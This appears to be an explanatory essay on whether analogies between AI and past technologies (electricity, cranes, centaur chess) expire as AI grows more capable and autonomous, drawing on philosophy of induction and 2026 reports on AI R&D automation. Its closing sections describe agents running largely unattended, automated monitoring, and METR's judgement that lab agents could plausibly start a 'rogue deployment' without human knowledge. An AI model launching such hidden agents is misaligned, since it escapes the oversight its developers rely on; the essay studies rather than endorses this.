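# Whether Analogies Between AI and Past Technologies Expire as AI Grows More Autonomous and Capable

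## How a comparison with a past technology supports a conclusion about AI

People often predict what artificial intelligence (AI) will do to jobs, firms or public safety by comparing it with an older technology, such as electricity, the internet, ordinary software or a crane. In these arguments by analogy, they reason that because AI is like the older technology in some way, something that was true of that technology is or will be true of AI. Because AI systems change from year to year while the history of a technology like electricity is fixed, a comparison that held for the AI systems of one period may fail for later ones. Understanding how that could happen first requires knowing what makes an analogy good, a question philosophers have worked on since Aristotle.

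### Source, target and warrant

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) defines an analogical argument as one that cites similarities people already accept between two systems to support the conclusion that the systems share something further. The familiar system is called the source, and the system the conclusion is about is called the target. In the example "an electric circuit is like a plumbing system", from Gentner and Smith's *Analogical Reasoning* (2012), the plumbing is the source and the circuit is the target.

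In *Analogy*, Gentner (2025) counts two systems as similar when the same relations hold in both, whatever their parts are made of. Water and electric charge have little in common, but the pressure difference along a pipe equals the flow times a constant (Δp = V̇k, for an ideal fluid), just as the voltage difference along a wire equals the current times a constant (Δv = iR). An electrician can therefore learn something about wires from what a plumber knows about pipes.

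An argument's warrant is what justifies moving from its premises to its conclusion. In deductive logic, the warrant comes from the meanings of words. Anyone who accepts that all men are mortal, and who understands "all" and "some", has to accept that some men are mortal. An analogical argument lacks this kind of warrant because its conclusion goes beyond its premises. For example, no one can work out how AI will affect a factory from the meanings of "electricity" and "AI".

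### Why resemblance alone proves little

One old answer is that the resemblance is itself the warrant. John Stuart Mill described the pattern in the nineteenth century, and the logician George Joyce later wrote it out in three lines:

> A is P.
> B resembles A in being M.
> Therefore, B is P.

The philosopher of science John D. Norton calls this pattern "bare analogy" in *The Material Theory of Induction* and lists many of its failures. Dark areas on the moon look like seas but contain no water. Whales resemble fish but neither breathe through gills nor lay eggs. Heat flows from hot places to cold ones much as a fluid flows, so physicists concluded that heat was a substance that nothing could create or destroy, until Joule and others showed that heat and work convert into each other. Sound waves travel through air and water waves through water, so physicists inferred that light waves needed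 a medium too. They called it the ether, and largely abandoned the idea after Einstein. Careful people drew these analogies, which looked strong until someone learned more about the target.

Joyce saw part of the problem and added the condition that M must have a causal connection with P. Norton points out that the failed analogies also meet this condition. Living underwater has a causal connection with having gills, but whales live underwater and have no gills.

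Adding more similarities does little to strengthen an analogy. Mill thought that every resemblance adds some probability to the conclusion unless we know it to be irrelevant, but it is hard to tell which resemblances are irrelevant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein, who compared swans with line segments. "Has the same colour as", among swans, has the same logical properties as "has the same length as", among lines: each thing bears the relation to itself, the relation runs both ways, and if it holds between A and B and between B and C, it holds between A and C. Swans of the same colour tend to gather in groups, but that is no reason to expect lines of the same length to do so, and finding more formal parallels of this sort would not change that.

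AI and electricity are both general-purpose technologies that need expensive infrastructure and have attracted enormous investment. Similarities like these don't support any conclusion about how long AI will take to change the economy until someone explains which similarity matters for the timing, and why.

### Norton's material theory of induction

Norton argues that facts about the particular subject justify every inductive inference, meaning every inference whose conclusion goes beyond its premises. The prolog of *The Material Theory of Induction* compares two arguments of exactly the same form: "Some men are mortal, so all men are mortal" and "Some men are Greeks, so all men are Greeks." Their form can't explain why the first is good and the second is silly. The explanation is that members of a species generally share biological traits such as mortality or a circulatory system, but not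 a nationality.

Norton sums this up in a slogan, "All induction is local." The facts of each subject determine which inferences are good there. In a later book, *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference*, he adds that nobody can combine these facts into a single system of rules that applies everywhere.

An inference is therefore good only so far as the fact behind it is true. Because some men are born of a mother, we can now safely infer that all men are. Norton imagines that scientists learn to make people in a test tube from synthetic DNA, with no mother to carry them. It would then no longer be true that all men are born of a mother, and the same inference would become a fallacy.

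In an analogy, a fact about both the source and the target warrants the inference. Norton calls it the "fact of analogy"; a plainer name is the shared fact. It has to attribute a definite property to the target that is enough to support the conclusion, not merely assert that the two systems are similar. Someone who doubts the analogy should therefore investigate the shared fact, and need not settle how many similarities it takes to outweigh a difference.

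Engineers already reason this way when they use the Reynolds analogy. Hot gas flowing through a tube loses momentum to the wall by friction, and it also loses heat to the wall. Textbooks propose that the same mechanism transports both, and express this as f/8 = St, where f measures the friction and St measures the rate of heat transfer. The equation is useful because friction is easy to measure and heat transfer is hard. Norton reports that engineers tested the analogy by measurement and found that it holds roughly for gases in turbulent flow, but fails for liquids and for any fluid that flows smoothly. The shared fact, that one mechanism transports both momentum and heat, is therefore true only of some fluids under some conditions, and the inference from friction to heat transfer is good only in those cases.

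### Galileo's mountains on the moon

Norton's clearest example is an argument that Galileo published in 1610. Through his telescope, Galileo saw patches of light and dark on the moon, not mountains. As the sunlit part of the moon grew, bright points appeared in the dark part, got bigger, and eventually joined the sunlit part. Galileo remembered that at sunrise on earth, light reaches the mountain tops while the plains are still dark.

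Norton reconstructs this argument in two steps, although it looks like a bare analogy: mountains make such patterns on earth, the moon has such patterns, so the moon has mountains.

Galileo first had to establish the shared fact that the dark patterns on the moon, like shadows on earth, are places where something blocks straight rays of sunlight. His evidence was that the patterns change just as shadows do. This step is inductive, so it could have gone wrong if some other mechanism produced the same patterns. Galileo himself conjectured that a layer of dense material surrounds the moon and interacts with sunlight. If that layer had bent the light strongly enough, the bright points could have been something like mirages, so he had to assume that it did not.

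Once he had the shared fact, the rest was geometry. A ray of sunlight grazes the moon at the edge of the lit part and carries on in a straight line until it hits a bright point at some distance d. The point must stand above the surface, since the surface curves away beneath the ray. If R is the moon's radius and h is the height of the point, then R, d and R + h are the sides of a right-angled triangle, and

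(R + h)² = R² + d², so h = √(R² + d²) − R.

Galileo saw some peaks light up more than a twentieth of the moon's diameter beyond the edge of its sunlit part. That distance, d, is about a tenth of the moon's radius, R, which makes the peaks' height, h, about half a percent of R. Galileo put the highest mountain at four miles, which Norton says compares well with modern estimates.

The earth is surprisingly unimportant to this argument. Galileo needed a fact about the moon, and the earth was a convenient way to express it. He could just as well have used a person turning their head in a room with one lantern, where the light reaches the tip of the nose before the rest of the face.

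### Bartha's articulation model

The philosopher Paul Bartha proposes a rival account, the articulation model, which he defends against a draft of Norton's book in *Norton's material theory of analogy* (2020). The model has two main requirements. First, the arguer must state a clear causal, logical or explanatory link, within the source, between the feature of interest and some other features. Second, there must be no compelling reason to deny that the same link could extend to the target.

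To apply the model, one lists the critical factors, which are the features of the source that are essential to the link, and looks for their counterparts in the target. At least one counterpart must be known to hold in the target, and none may be known to fail. If the analogy passes, its conclusion is "prima facie plausible", by which Bartha means that it is a serious possibility and worth investigating. This is much weaker than saying it is probable.

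He illustrates the model with rectangles and boxes. Of all rectangles with the same perimeter, the square has the largest area. If one side is x and the two sides add up to a constant c, the area is x(c − x), and calculus puts the maximum at x = c/2, where the sides are equal. This proof depends on the formulas for perimeter and area, the fixed perimeter, and a theorem about where functions reach their maximum. Rectangular boxes have a counterpart for each of these, so it is reasonable to conjecture that the cube has the largest volume of all boxes with the same surface area, and to look for a proof.

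Nobody needed a general theorem covering both rectangles and boxes to make this conjecture, and that is Bartha's main objection to Norton. He agrees that no universal rule separates good analogies from bad ones, and that Norton is right about Galileo, because optics gave Galileo independent support for the shared fact. But he argues that in many other analogies, people reach the shared fact only at the end of their reasoning. The prospect of finding it guides them, whereas Norton's theory needs the fact to support the inference from the start.

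Bartha's best case comes from nineteenth-century physics. Hydrogen gives off light only at certain frequencies, called spectral lines. Stokes and Stoney suggested that the lines might come from something like a tuning fork or a vibrating string, which also produces only certain frequencies. If so, the frequencies should stand in whole-number ratios, and physicists looked for such ratios. Only the analogy supported the idea that atoms behave like tuning forks. Bartha concludes that the argument had no warrant at all on Norton's theory, although many people at the time found it plausible. He thinks it stayed viable until the evidence ruled the ratios out.

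Norton (2021), in *Author's responses*, accepts the description and does not see it as a problem. He grants that scientists may discover the shared fact only at the end, because his account concerns what makes an analogical inference good, not how scientists find their analogies. Scientists need not be able to state the shared fact, just as many physicists rely on the axiom of choice without realising it, but the fact must be true. Norton considers it "just as it should be" that the inference from violin strings to atoms had no warrant, since spectral lines come from quantum jumps and atoms do not vibrate like violin strings.

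Bartha and Norton are largely answering different questions. Bartha asks whether a physicist in the 1870s had a good reason to spend time looking for whole-number ratios, and it seems clear that he did. In 1749, Benjamin Franklin also used analogy as a reason to investigate. He listed twelve properties that lightning shares with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, noted that pointed metal attracts the fluid, and proposed an experiment to see whether it attracts lightning too. Norton asks whether the tuning fork gave anyone a reason to believe that the ratios existed. His answer has the awkward consequence that the best physicist of the time could not have known that the inference was worthless.

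Both standards are useful for comparisons with AI, but people should not confuse them. If someone compares AI with electricity in order to suggest a research project, passing Bartha's tests is enough. If someone offers the comparison as a forecast, and a government or a firm plans around it, then there had better be a shared fact, it had better be true, and there should be evidence for it besides the comparison. (Critics of Norton ask what warrants belief in the shared fact in its turn, and whether the chain ever stops, which matters most for facts about the future.)

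### Electricity and AI in Norton's form

In *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is a "normal" technology, as they consider electricity and the internet to be, however much these changed the world. They expect AI's transformative economic effects to be slow, "on the timescale of decades", partly because a new method has to pass through several stages before it affects the economy. Researchers invent it, companies build products with it, and people start using the products. The last stage is diffusion, which Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* summarises as changes to processes, organizational structures, laws and norms.

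The comparison with electricity applies to this last stage. In a set of slides, Narayanan writes that diffusion "requires changes to organizations and business models", and he gives the electrification of factories as the historical analogy. Newport, in *On the Dynamo and Email*, retells the story from the economic historian Paul David. Factories around 1900 ran on one huge steam engine, which turned overhead shafts that drove every machine through belts and pulleys. Many owners replaced the steam engine with a giant electric dynamo and kept the rest. Putting a small motor on each machine was better, but it took decades to catch on.

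Put in Norton's form, the argument runs:

1. Electricity took decades to change factories.
2. Electricity and AI both pay off only after organizations rebuild their work.
3. So AI's economic effects will take decades.

This is a reconstruction. Narayanan and Kapoor present a worldview and what they take to be the median outcome, and they do not claim to have a proof. Line 1 describes the source of the analogy, as the earth was for Galileo. Line 2 states the shared fact, and the conclusion depends on what that fact implies about AI.

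Line 2 isn't quite strong enough, because it puts the rebuilding before the payoff but leaves out how long the rebuilding takes. An organization that could rebuild its work in six months would satisfy line 2 and make line 3 false. The argument also needs the claim that the rebuilding is as slow for AI as it was for electricity. Narayanan makes a claim of this kind, that "adoption happens at human speed". So the full shared fact is that the payoff comes only after organizations rebuild their work, and that people do the rebuilding at roughly the same pace as before.

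Bartha's model helps to show how this inference could fail. It requires asking which features of electricity were essential to the delay, and whether AI is known to lack any of them. One candidate is that an electric motor cannot redesign the factory around it, so managers and engineers had to do that. If AI systems came to do much of the redesigning themselves, AI would lack a feature essential to the delay, and the dynamo's history would no longer support a forecast of decades. Whether they can do so depends on which systems are considered and when.

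Capability is what a system can do when someone tests it. A system can have a capability that nobody uses, so a high test score does not show that any workplace has changed.

Autonomy is how much a system does without a person deciding or approving each step. It depends partly on how people set the system up, so the same model can have very little autonomy in a chat window and a great deal when its user leaves it to work overnight.

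An agent is an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. An agent can still have little autonomy, for instance if a person has to approve every action.

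## What it means for an analogy to expire

An analogy expires when the shared fact it rests on stops being true of the target. People who worry about this with AI usually reason that AI systems resemble older technologies in some respects because they cannot yet do very much, or because people do not yet let them do very much alone, and that both are changing.

### The argument for expiry

Written out in full, the worry is an argument with four premises:

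1. A shared fact is what warrants an analogy between AI and an older technology.
2. The shared fact is true of today's AI systems only because their capability or autonomy is limited.
3. AI systems are gaining capability and autonomy.
4. These gains will go far enough to remove the limits on which the shared fact depends.
5. So the shared fact will lapse, and the analogy will expire.

The argument applies to each analogy separately, because different analogies rest on different shared facts. For example, a critic could refute it for the comparison with electricity without refuting it for the comparison with cranes.

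To refute premise 1, a critic would have to show that an analogy can support a conclusion without any shared fact, or that it can stop supporting one while all the facts stay the same. *The Facts of the Matter*, a reply to Norton, leaves room for the second possibility. It argues that the main disputes between theories of induction depend on judgements about the proper standards and aims of induction, which the facts of a case do not settle. If so, an analogy might stop supporting a conclusion because people began to hold it to a higher standard, for example when AI moved from recommending films to helping run power stations. Norton answers a similar point with the example of the first atomic bomb test. The physicists had reason to be alarmed by the possibility of a chain reaction that would destroy the planet. Their alarm affected what they should do, but it did not change how strongly the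 evidence counted for or against such a reaction. On his view, high stakes are a reason to get better evidence for a shared fact, but they don't affect whether the fact is true.

Premise 2 depends heavily on the word "only". Suppose doctors check an AI system's prescriptions both because it makes mistakes and because the law requires a doctor's signature. If the system stopped making mistakes, they would still have to sign. A critic can therefore refute premise 2 for a particular fact by finding something else, such as a law, that would keep the fact true.

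Premise 3 is the easiest to test. Several years of flat test scores would refute it for capability. Autonomy needs a separate check, because a firm can buy a much more capable model and still approve every step it takes.

Premise 4 is a prediction, and by Norton's theory it needs a warrant too. Someone who infers future growth in AI from past growth has to identify a fact that makes the inference like the one from "some men are mortal" to "all men are mortal", rather than the one from "some men are Greek" to "all men are Greek". A critic could refute premise 4 by showing that the growth will stop too soon, or that it will come in abilities the shared fact does not depend on.

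### Four ways for a comparison to fail

Expiring is only one way an analogy can fail. Suppose someone argues that users are responsible for what an AI system does, as a crane operator is responsible for the load. Their reason is that the system acts only when its user tells it to, just as a crane moves only when its operator works the controls.

That claim may never have been true. Perhaps the system had been running scheduled jobs all along and nobody had noticed. In that case the comparison was wrong from the first day, like Stoney's comparison of hydrogen atoms with violin strings, because atoms made quantum jumps long before physicists discovered them.

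An analogy expires in only one of the four failures, when the fact it relies on was once true but no longer is. For example, a system might answer questions in a chat window in spring, but by autumn the firm that runs it has connected it to other software and lets it pick its own jobs from a queue at night. The comparison was good in spring but stopped holding when the system changed.

Sometimes the fact still holds, but the argument is about something outside its scope, which is the set of systems, users, tasks and dates the fact is claimed to cover. The chat assistant may still act only when someone asks, while a lawyer uses the crane comparison to assign blame for a quite different agent that the same company sells. Norton met a problem of scope in his own example of Marie Curie, whom he described as inferring from a few samples of radium chloride that all samples form crystals like those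 of barium chloride. After a critic, Pat Corvini, objected, Norton changed "all samples" to "all samples prepared under comparable conditions". Temperature, impurities and the speed of evaporation might all make a difference, and he thinks the chemists of the time probably limited their claim in this way without saying so.

An analogy can also hold for one time and place but not for another. Bartha describes archaeologists who interpret ancient rock art by asking what similar images mean to the San people in recent times. They have applied this comparison to art that the San's direct ancestors made 3,000 years ago and to European cave art at least 20,000 years old. The comparison may well be right for the ancestors' art, but that is little evidence that it is right for the European art.

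Finally, the evidence may be stale, meaning too old to show whether the fact still holds. If the only survey of how people use the AI system is three years old, and the system has had several major updates since, nobody knows whether the crane comparison is still good.

If the fact used to be true and no longer is, the conclusions people drew from it years ago are unaffected, but if it was never true, those conclusions were unsupported too.

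### Fact and knowledge

A lapsed fact and stale evidence are the hardest pair to tell apart because in both cases people rely on an old claim. A dispute about Norton's theory helps distinguish them.

Skeels argues in *A Tale of Two Nortons* that Norton has put forward two theories without noticing. In some passages, Norton writes that facts justify an inference "whether the inducing scientist is aware of them or not". In others, he writes as if the scientist must know the facts. Skeels calls these the fact version and the knowledge version, and thinks neither solves Hume's problem of induction, which is how to justify inferring things we have not observed from things we have.

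Skeels's case against the fact version builds on an objection by the philosopher Thomas Kelly. If it were enough for the right fact to be true, people would reason well merely by living in a world that happened to suit their inferences, even if they had no reason to think it did. He adds a practical difficulty, which he calls "Norton's Decision". Someone who cannot tell whether the warranting fact is true must either make an inference she does not recognise as justified or make none, and the fact version does not help her choose.

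Norton replies that his one theory answers both which inductive inferences are good and how we can know that a particular one is good. The good ones are those that a true fact warrants, and we can know that an inference is good by assuring ourselves that the fact is true. He admits that one sentence he wrote in 2003 conflated the two questions. De Grefte's *Epistemic Benefits of the Material Theory of Induction* similarly distinguishes the support that one proposition gives another, which belongs to logic, from a person's justification for a belief.

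A shared fact lapses when AI systems, or the ways people use them, change so that it is no longer true. The evidence for it goes stale when nobody has checked recently enough, given how quickly things have been changing. Either can happen without the other. Suppose a firm confirms in January that its AI system acts only on request, and in February an engineer switches on a feature that lets it start jobs by itself. By March the fact has lapsed, although the firm was fairly careful and checked only two months earlier. Another firm has not checked for five years, but its system is simple and has never changed, so the fact still holds even though the evidence is stale. The second firm is right by luck, which is the sort of case that troubled Kelly.

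Skeels's complaint has force for planners, who can act only on evidence. But the idea of expiry needs the fact version, because evidence can go out of date only if there is something independent of it that it can be wrong about. The two sides are also closer in practice than the dispute suggests. Norton says in *A Material Theory of Induction*, the 2003 paper that began the discussion, that we control the risk in an induction by investigating the support for the facts underneath it.

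### Centaur chess

In 1997 the world chess champion Garry Kasparov lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue. A year later he played in the first event of a new kind of chess, in which both players could consult a chess program, or engine, before each move. A human player with an engine became known as a centaur. The largest contests were eight "freestyle" tournaments between 2005 and 2008, where players could use any computers they liked and work in teams.

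The first of these tournaments made centaurs famous. According to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005), the winners were two amateurs with modest American ratings of 1685 and 1398. Using three computers, they beat teams of strong grandmasters, who hold the highest title in chess. That result compares some centaurs with others, while the evidence about engines playing alone came from Hydra, a chess machine with far more powerful hardware than its rivals. ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* reported that both versions of Hydra failed to get through the main tournament, though some people had expected the hardware to guarantee it a place in the final. Only the larger version, which had some human help, had a chance.

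People have since used centaur chess to argue that humans will stay useful at work however good AI becomes. They reason that a person with an engine outplays the engine alone, and using AI at work is like playing with an engine, so people with AI will outperform AI alone. For the analogy to hold, a person in both settings must notice things the machine misses and be able to tell when to overrule it.

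The record from those years is less clear than the story. ChessBase's *Zor_champ wins Second PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* reports that a team running Hydra won the second tournament after holding off a German centaur team in the last round. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, by the computer scientist Kenneth Regan in about 2013, compares 850 performances from all eight tournaments with about as many by engines playing alone in the same years. It uses a newer engine, Stockfish 4, to evaluate the moves on three measures. The freestyle players chose the same move as Stockfish far more often than the engines did, and produced 85 of the top 100 performances on that measure. But on the other two measures, both of average error size, they did slightly worse than the engines. The centaurs' advantage in those years was probably real, but it depends on how one measures good play.

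By then, nobody disputed that an engine could beat a person playing alone. In *Can A GM And Rybka Beat Stockfish?*, the grandmaster Naroditsky assumed that even Magnus Carlsen would have no chance in a four- or five-game match. The open question was whether a person added anything to an engine. In 2013 the economist Tyler Cowen, among others, found it increasingly hard to see any major advantage in pairing the two. In a 2017 freestyle tournament, an engine came first and the best centaur, a person playing with an engine, came third. One tournament does not prove much, but the advantage had probably disappeared by then, though no one can say in which year.

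People went on citing the centaur, a human paired with a chess engine. In 2016 the US deputy defense secretary, Robert Work, took it as a model for warfare. In 2017 Kasparov was still confident that an engine with the right operator could beat the best machines. In 2018 the writer James Bridle claimed that an average player with an average computer could beat the most sophisticated supercomputer. His claim resembles what happened in 2005, but by 2018 that evidence was thirteen years old and the claim was probably false.

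Chess, the source in the argument about work, has changed. The later tournaments show that people can stop adding anything to AI in a field within about a decade, and that chess is no longer a current example of a field where they do add something. Only evidence from accountancy or medicine could show that the same has happened there. An analogy with the chess of 2005 as its source and the chess of 2017 as its target would be one that has lapsed in the strict sense.

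Norton and Bartha would describe that lapse differently. For Norton, the inference from old chess to new chess lost its warrant as soon as engines stopped benefiting from human help, even though nobody noticed when that happened, so everyone who repeated the inference afterwards committed a fallacy.

On Bartha's model, the lapse matters only when people learn of it. In 2005, players knew that a person could catch some of an engine's mistakes. Around 2013 they were no longer sure, but doubt about one essential feature is not enough to defeat an analogy. New engines had always differed from old ones in speed and programming, but those differences did not matter. The analogy failed once people learned of a relevant difference, which was that the new engines no longer made mistakes a person could catch.

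Bartha defends this tolerance of the unknown with an argument from symmetry. If you knew only as much about the source as you now know about the target, you would be right to treat the source's result as a serious possibility, since it turned out to be true. You should therefore treat the same result in the target as a serious possibility too. If you know that the target lacks an essential feature, the two situations no longer match. A drawback for forecasting is that an analogy can pass Bartha's test for years after its shared fact no longer holds, if nobody checks.

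### Carpenter and Riley

Judges also reason by analogy when they decide whether an earlier ruling covers a new case, and they publish their reasons. In the United States, police generally need a search warrant (a judge's permission, unrelated to the warrant of an argument) to search a person's private things. In *United States v. Miller* (1976) and *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Supreme Court ruled that police did not need one to obtain a customer's bank records or a list of the numbers dialled from a phone. The Court reasoned that customers could not expect this information to stay private because they had voluntarily given it to a company.

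*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) concerned a man suspected of a series of robberies. The FBI had no search warrant when it obtained phone company records that placed his phone at 12,898 points over about four months. The government argued that these, too, were business records containing information a customer had shared with a company.

The Court declined, by five votes to four, to extend the 1970s rulings. Chief Justice Roberts gave two main reasons, both about the shared fact. A mobile phone leaves location records whenever it is on, without any action by its owner, and it is hard to live without one, so the owner does not really volunteer the information. The records are also a nearly complete account of a person's movements, whereas a list of dialled numbers reveals much less. Justice Kennedy, dissenting, saw no difference between location records and the other business records the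 government could already obtain. Both sides were arguing about whether a particular fact was true of the new records, which is the question Norton would tell them to ask.

The Court left *Miller* and *Smith* in place because bank slips and dialled numbers had not changed. The government's argument failed because it went beyond the scope of those rulings.

The Court had done something similar in *Riley v. California* (2014). Since *United States v. Robinson* (1973), in which an officer found heroin in a cigarette packet, police had been able to search whatever an arrested person was carrying without a warrant. The government claimed that searching the data on a phone was "materially indistinguishable" from this. Roberts wrote that this was like saying a ride on horseback was materially indistinguishable from a flight to the moon. The older rule existed to protect officers and to stop suspects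 destroying evidence, but data cannot injure anyone, and a phone can hold the records of a whole life. The amount an object holds had made little difference between a packet and a wallet, but in Bartha's terms it became relevant with the phone. The Court ruled unanimously that police generally need a warrant to search the data on an arrested person's phone, though they can still search physical items such as cigarette packets without one.

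In *Carpenter*, the shared fact never lapsed if the target is dialled numbers, but it did if we describe the target more broadly as phone company records. In 1979 it was roughly true that phone companies had limited information about their customers, and that the customers had chosen to share it. This was false by the time the FBI asked for the location records.

### Whether anything really expires

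This suggests an objection to the idea that analogies expire. If people with chess engines played better than engines alone in 2005, that will always be true of 2005. The engines of 2017 are a different target, and anyone who applies the 2005 result to them makes the same mistake the government made in *Carpenter*. On this view, analogies never expire, and people only misapply analogies that are still good.

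Much of this is right. It fits Norton's correction to the Curie example, where the claim had always been about comparable conditions. It explains why a lapse does not discredit people who relied on the analogy while the fact held. It also shows that a lapsed fact is closely related to an argument used outside its scope, because if the scope includes a period, the lapse ends that period.

But the objection depends on people stating the date, and they rarely do. "AI is just a tool" doesn't specify a system or a year. The word "AI" refers to whatever systems exist when someone says it, so the sentence can go from true to false without changing. A reader who finds it in an old article can't tell from the wording that this has happened.

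Adding a date to the shared fact keeps the claim from expiring, but it also limits what the claim supports. A fact about the AI systems of 2026 supports conclusions about those systems, and someone who compares AI with electricity usually wants to know about a later year, such as 2040. To reach a conclusion about 2040, the objector has to predict that the shared fact will still be true then. That prediction needs its own evidence, and it is easy to overlook when the date is left out.

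The philosopher Alan Baker proposes accepting rules of induction as defaults until a counterexample turns up, and one could argue that old analogies deserve the same treatment. Norton answers that a default makes sense only where the rule mostly gives the right result, as when people say that lightning strikes the tallest object. Otherwise, whoever uses the rule has to show that it fits the case. An analogy that has mostly given the right result may be a safe default if its target hardly changes. With chess engines, the default stopped being safe within about ten years, and people who repeated the centaur story in 2018 were still relying on it.

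## Tool-like use

People who say that AI is "just a tool" may mean that it is a tool by nature, however people use it, or only that people use it like other tools. The second claim is more useful to examine because anyone can check it by watching people work. Tool-like use in this sense describes how people use a system, so it can differ between users of the same system and change over time.

### Four tests

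A system is in tool-like use if it passes four tests:

1. Starting: a person starts each task.
2. Goals: a person sets the goal.
3. Attendance: the system works only while somebody attends to it.
4. Limits: the system's effects stay within the task that the person assigned.

A crane on a building site normally passes all of these tests. It stays still until the operator works the controls, takes the load where the operator chooses, stops when the operator lets go, and moves nothing else. Other tools fail some of them. A washing machine finishes its cycle while its owner is out shopping, and a thermostat turns on the heating without anyone asking. "AI is a tool" is therefore vague about the kind of tool as well as the kind of AI, and anyone who draws a conclusion from it has to say which kind of tool they mean.

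Developers build agents to need less supervision than a crane. To count as an agent in the AI Agent Index's *Further Details* at the end of 2025, a product had to work with minimal human oversight, plan towards complex goals with at least three autonomous tool calls, have write access to its environment, and handle vague instructions. Such a product is used like a tool only if its user watches it closely.

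One practical conclusion people draw from tool-like use is that the user is responsible, as in the earlier crane example. If a person started the task, chose its aim, was there to stop it, and got only the effects of what they asked for, nobody else is better placed to answer for the result, unless the tool was defective.

The other conclusion is that harm grows with use. If every harmful act belongs to a task that a person started, and no task has effects beyond its limits, then total harm is roughly the number of tasks times the average harm per task. A government could estimate next year's harm from next year's use, much as it can estimate road accidents from miles driven. The estimate fails if systems start tasks themselves, because the number of tasks then no longer depends on how often people ask for them. It also fails if tasks have effects beyond their limits, because one task could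 then do more harm than a million others.

### Narayanan's crane

In a July 2026 keynote at a machine learning conference in Seoul, Narayanan defended comparing AI to a crane. The newsletter AI as Normal Technology published the transcript as *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026).

He divides software engineering into deciding what to build, writing and debugging the code, and delivering it, which includes testing the code and understanding it well enough to be accountable for it. Coding agents speed up the writing and debugging, which he thinks was only about a third of the work before. A software engineer therefore becomes something like a crane or forklift operator. The machine does "the cognitive heavy lifting, but the person still remains in control." He thinks this is already true of software engineering and will increasingly be true of other professions.

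Good evidence supports this description. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of those about how to do it. Claude also did more work per instruction for people who knew more about the subject, much as a skilled operator gets more out of a crane. But the study covers only interactive sessions, where a person gives instructions, so it was likely to find people in charge. It doesn't measure how much work agents do outside such sessions.

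Narayanan expects his framework to hold unless there is a discontinuity, for instance through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own better successors. He also warns against using agents as black boxes, where the user writes a prompt and leaves the agent to work unsupervised. He calls this "very dangerous" and thinks it would lead people to gradually give up control.

An operator controls a crane because of how the machine works, whereas control over an AI agent depends partly on its user's habits. Narayanan's talk therefore partly describes how people work with AI and partly advises them on how they should. Only the description can supply a fact that AI and cranes share, and it stops being true of anyone who ignores the advice.

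### Who starts the work and sets the goal

AI companies are the best place to look for a change in who sets the goals, because their staff have the strongest models and use them heavily. In September 2026 Anthropic published a prototype R&D Automation Index, which measures how much of its own AI research and development Claude performs. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the scale, which comes from the research group Epoch AI. It runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where AI works with no person involved. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

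Claude led less than 1% of the work in February 2026 and 26% in August, but people were still setting the goals, because at AL4 a person writes the high-level prompt. Only at AL5 would the system find the problem itself, and Anthropic said that none of the work it measured had reached that level. People did have to specify less. Someone who writes a high-level prompt and supervises the result is more like a site manager who tells a crane operator what to lift than like the operator.

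Anthropic rated its own work, using Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026) reports that the company acknowledges there is no standard method for such ratings and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky. The exact figure of 26% therefore deserves little confidence. The direction of change is more believable, as long as Anthropic rated both months the same way.

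METR, an outside nonprofit that tests AI systems, spent eleven weeks investigating Anthropic's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports METR's finding that human researchers remain in control and use AI largely as a research assistant, though METR saw "some signs" that fully autonomous contributions would matter more soon.

Outsiders can't fully check this conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the investigators found most informative. In a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check, but defended them because the details could help other developers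 go faster.

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, reports much the same about itself. "People still set our research priorities," according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), and people also decide which results to pursue and whether to deploy a system. It adds that high-level planning is a minimal fraction of what its agents write. That small share is only limited evidence that people make the important decisions, because plans are shorter than programs and an agent could make an important decision in very few words.

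OpenAI also says it is making strong progress towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Fortune (2026) describes this as a system that could set its own research questions. If OpenAI builds it and uses it that way, the system will fail the test of goals.

It is already less clear who starts each task. OpenAI counts how many agents a researcher runs at once, including subagents that the researcher's own agents launch. One could reasonably say that the researcher started the whole job and the subagents are parts of it, just as one switch starts many parts of a machine. But then the number of agents running is a poor measure of how many a person asked for.

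For its *Progress Report* (2026), METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that agents at these companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge. This was a judgement about what the agents could do and does not depend on any of them having done it.

### Attendance

Agents most clearly fail the test of attendance inside the companies that build them. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, puts the number at over 30,000.

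The ratio of agents' running time to people's working time is more informative. iXBT's *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026), a Russian report on a study by Anthropic, says that the total running time of the company's agents first exceeded its employees' working time in March 2026. By August, the interactive agents alone ran six times as long as the people operating them worked. In OpenAI's research organization, agents' running time was below people's working time until June, but was 3.1 times as long by mid-August.

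These figures measure running time, which may include a lot of useless work. They also don't prove that the agents ran unsupervised, since one person can loosely supervise six at once. But a crane operator does not run six cranes at once. In an earlier staff survey, now out of date as evidence of how the company works, Anthropic found that most employees could "fully delegate" no more than a fifth of their work and that using Claude generally involved active supervision.

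Software, rather than people, does much of the monitoring. Mint reports that an automated monitor checks every action by Anthropic's agents before it happens, usually within seconds, while people see about 50 high-priority cases a week.

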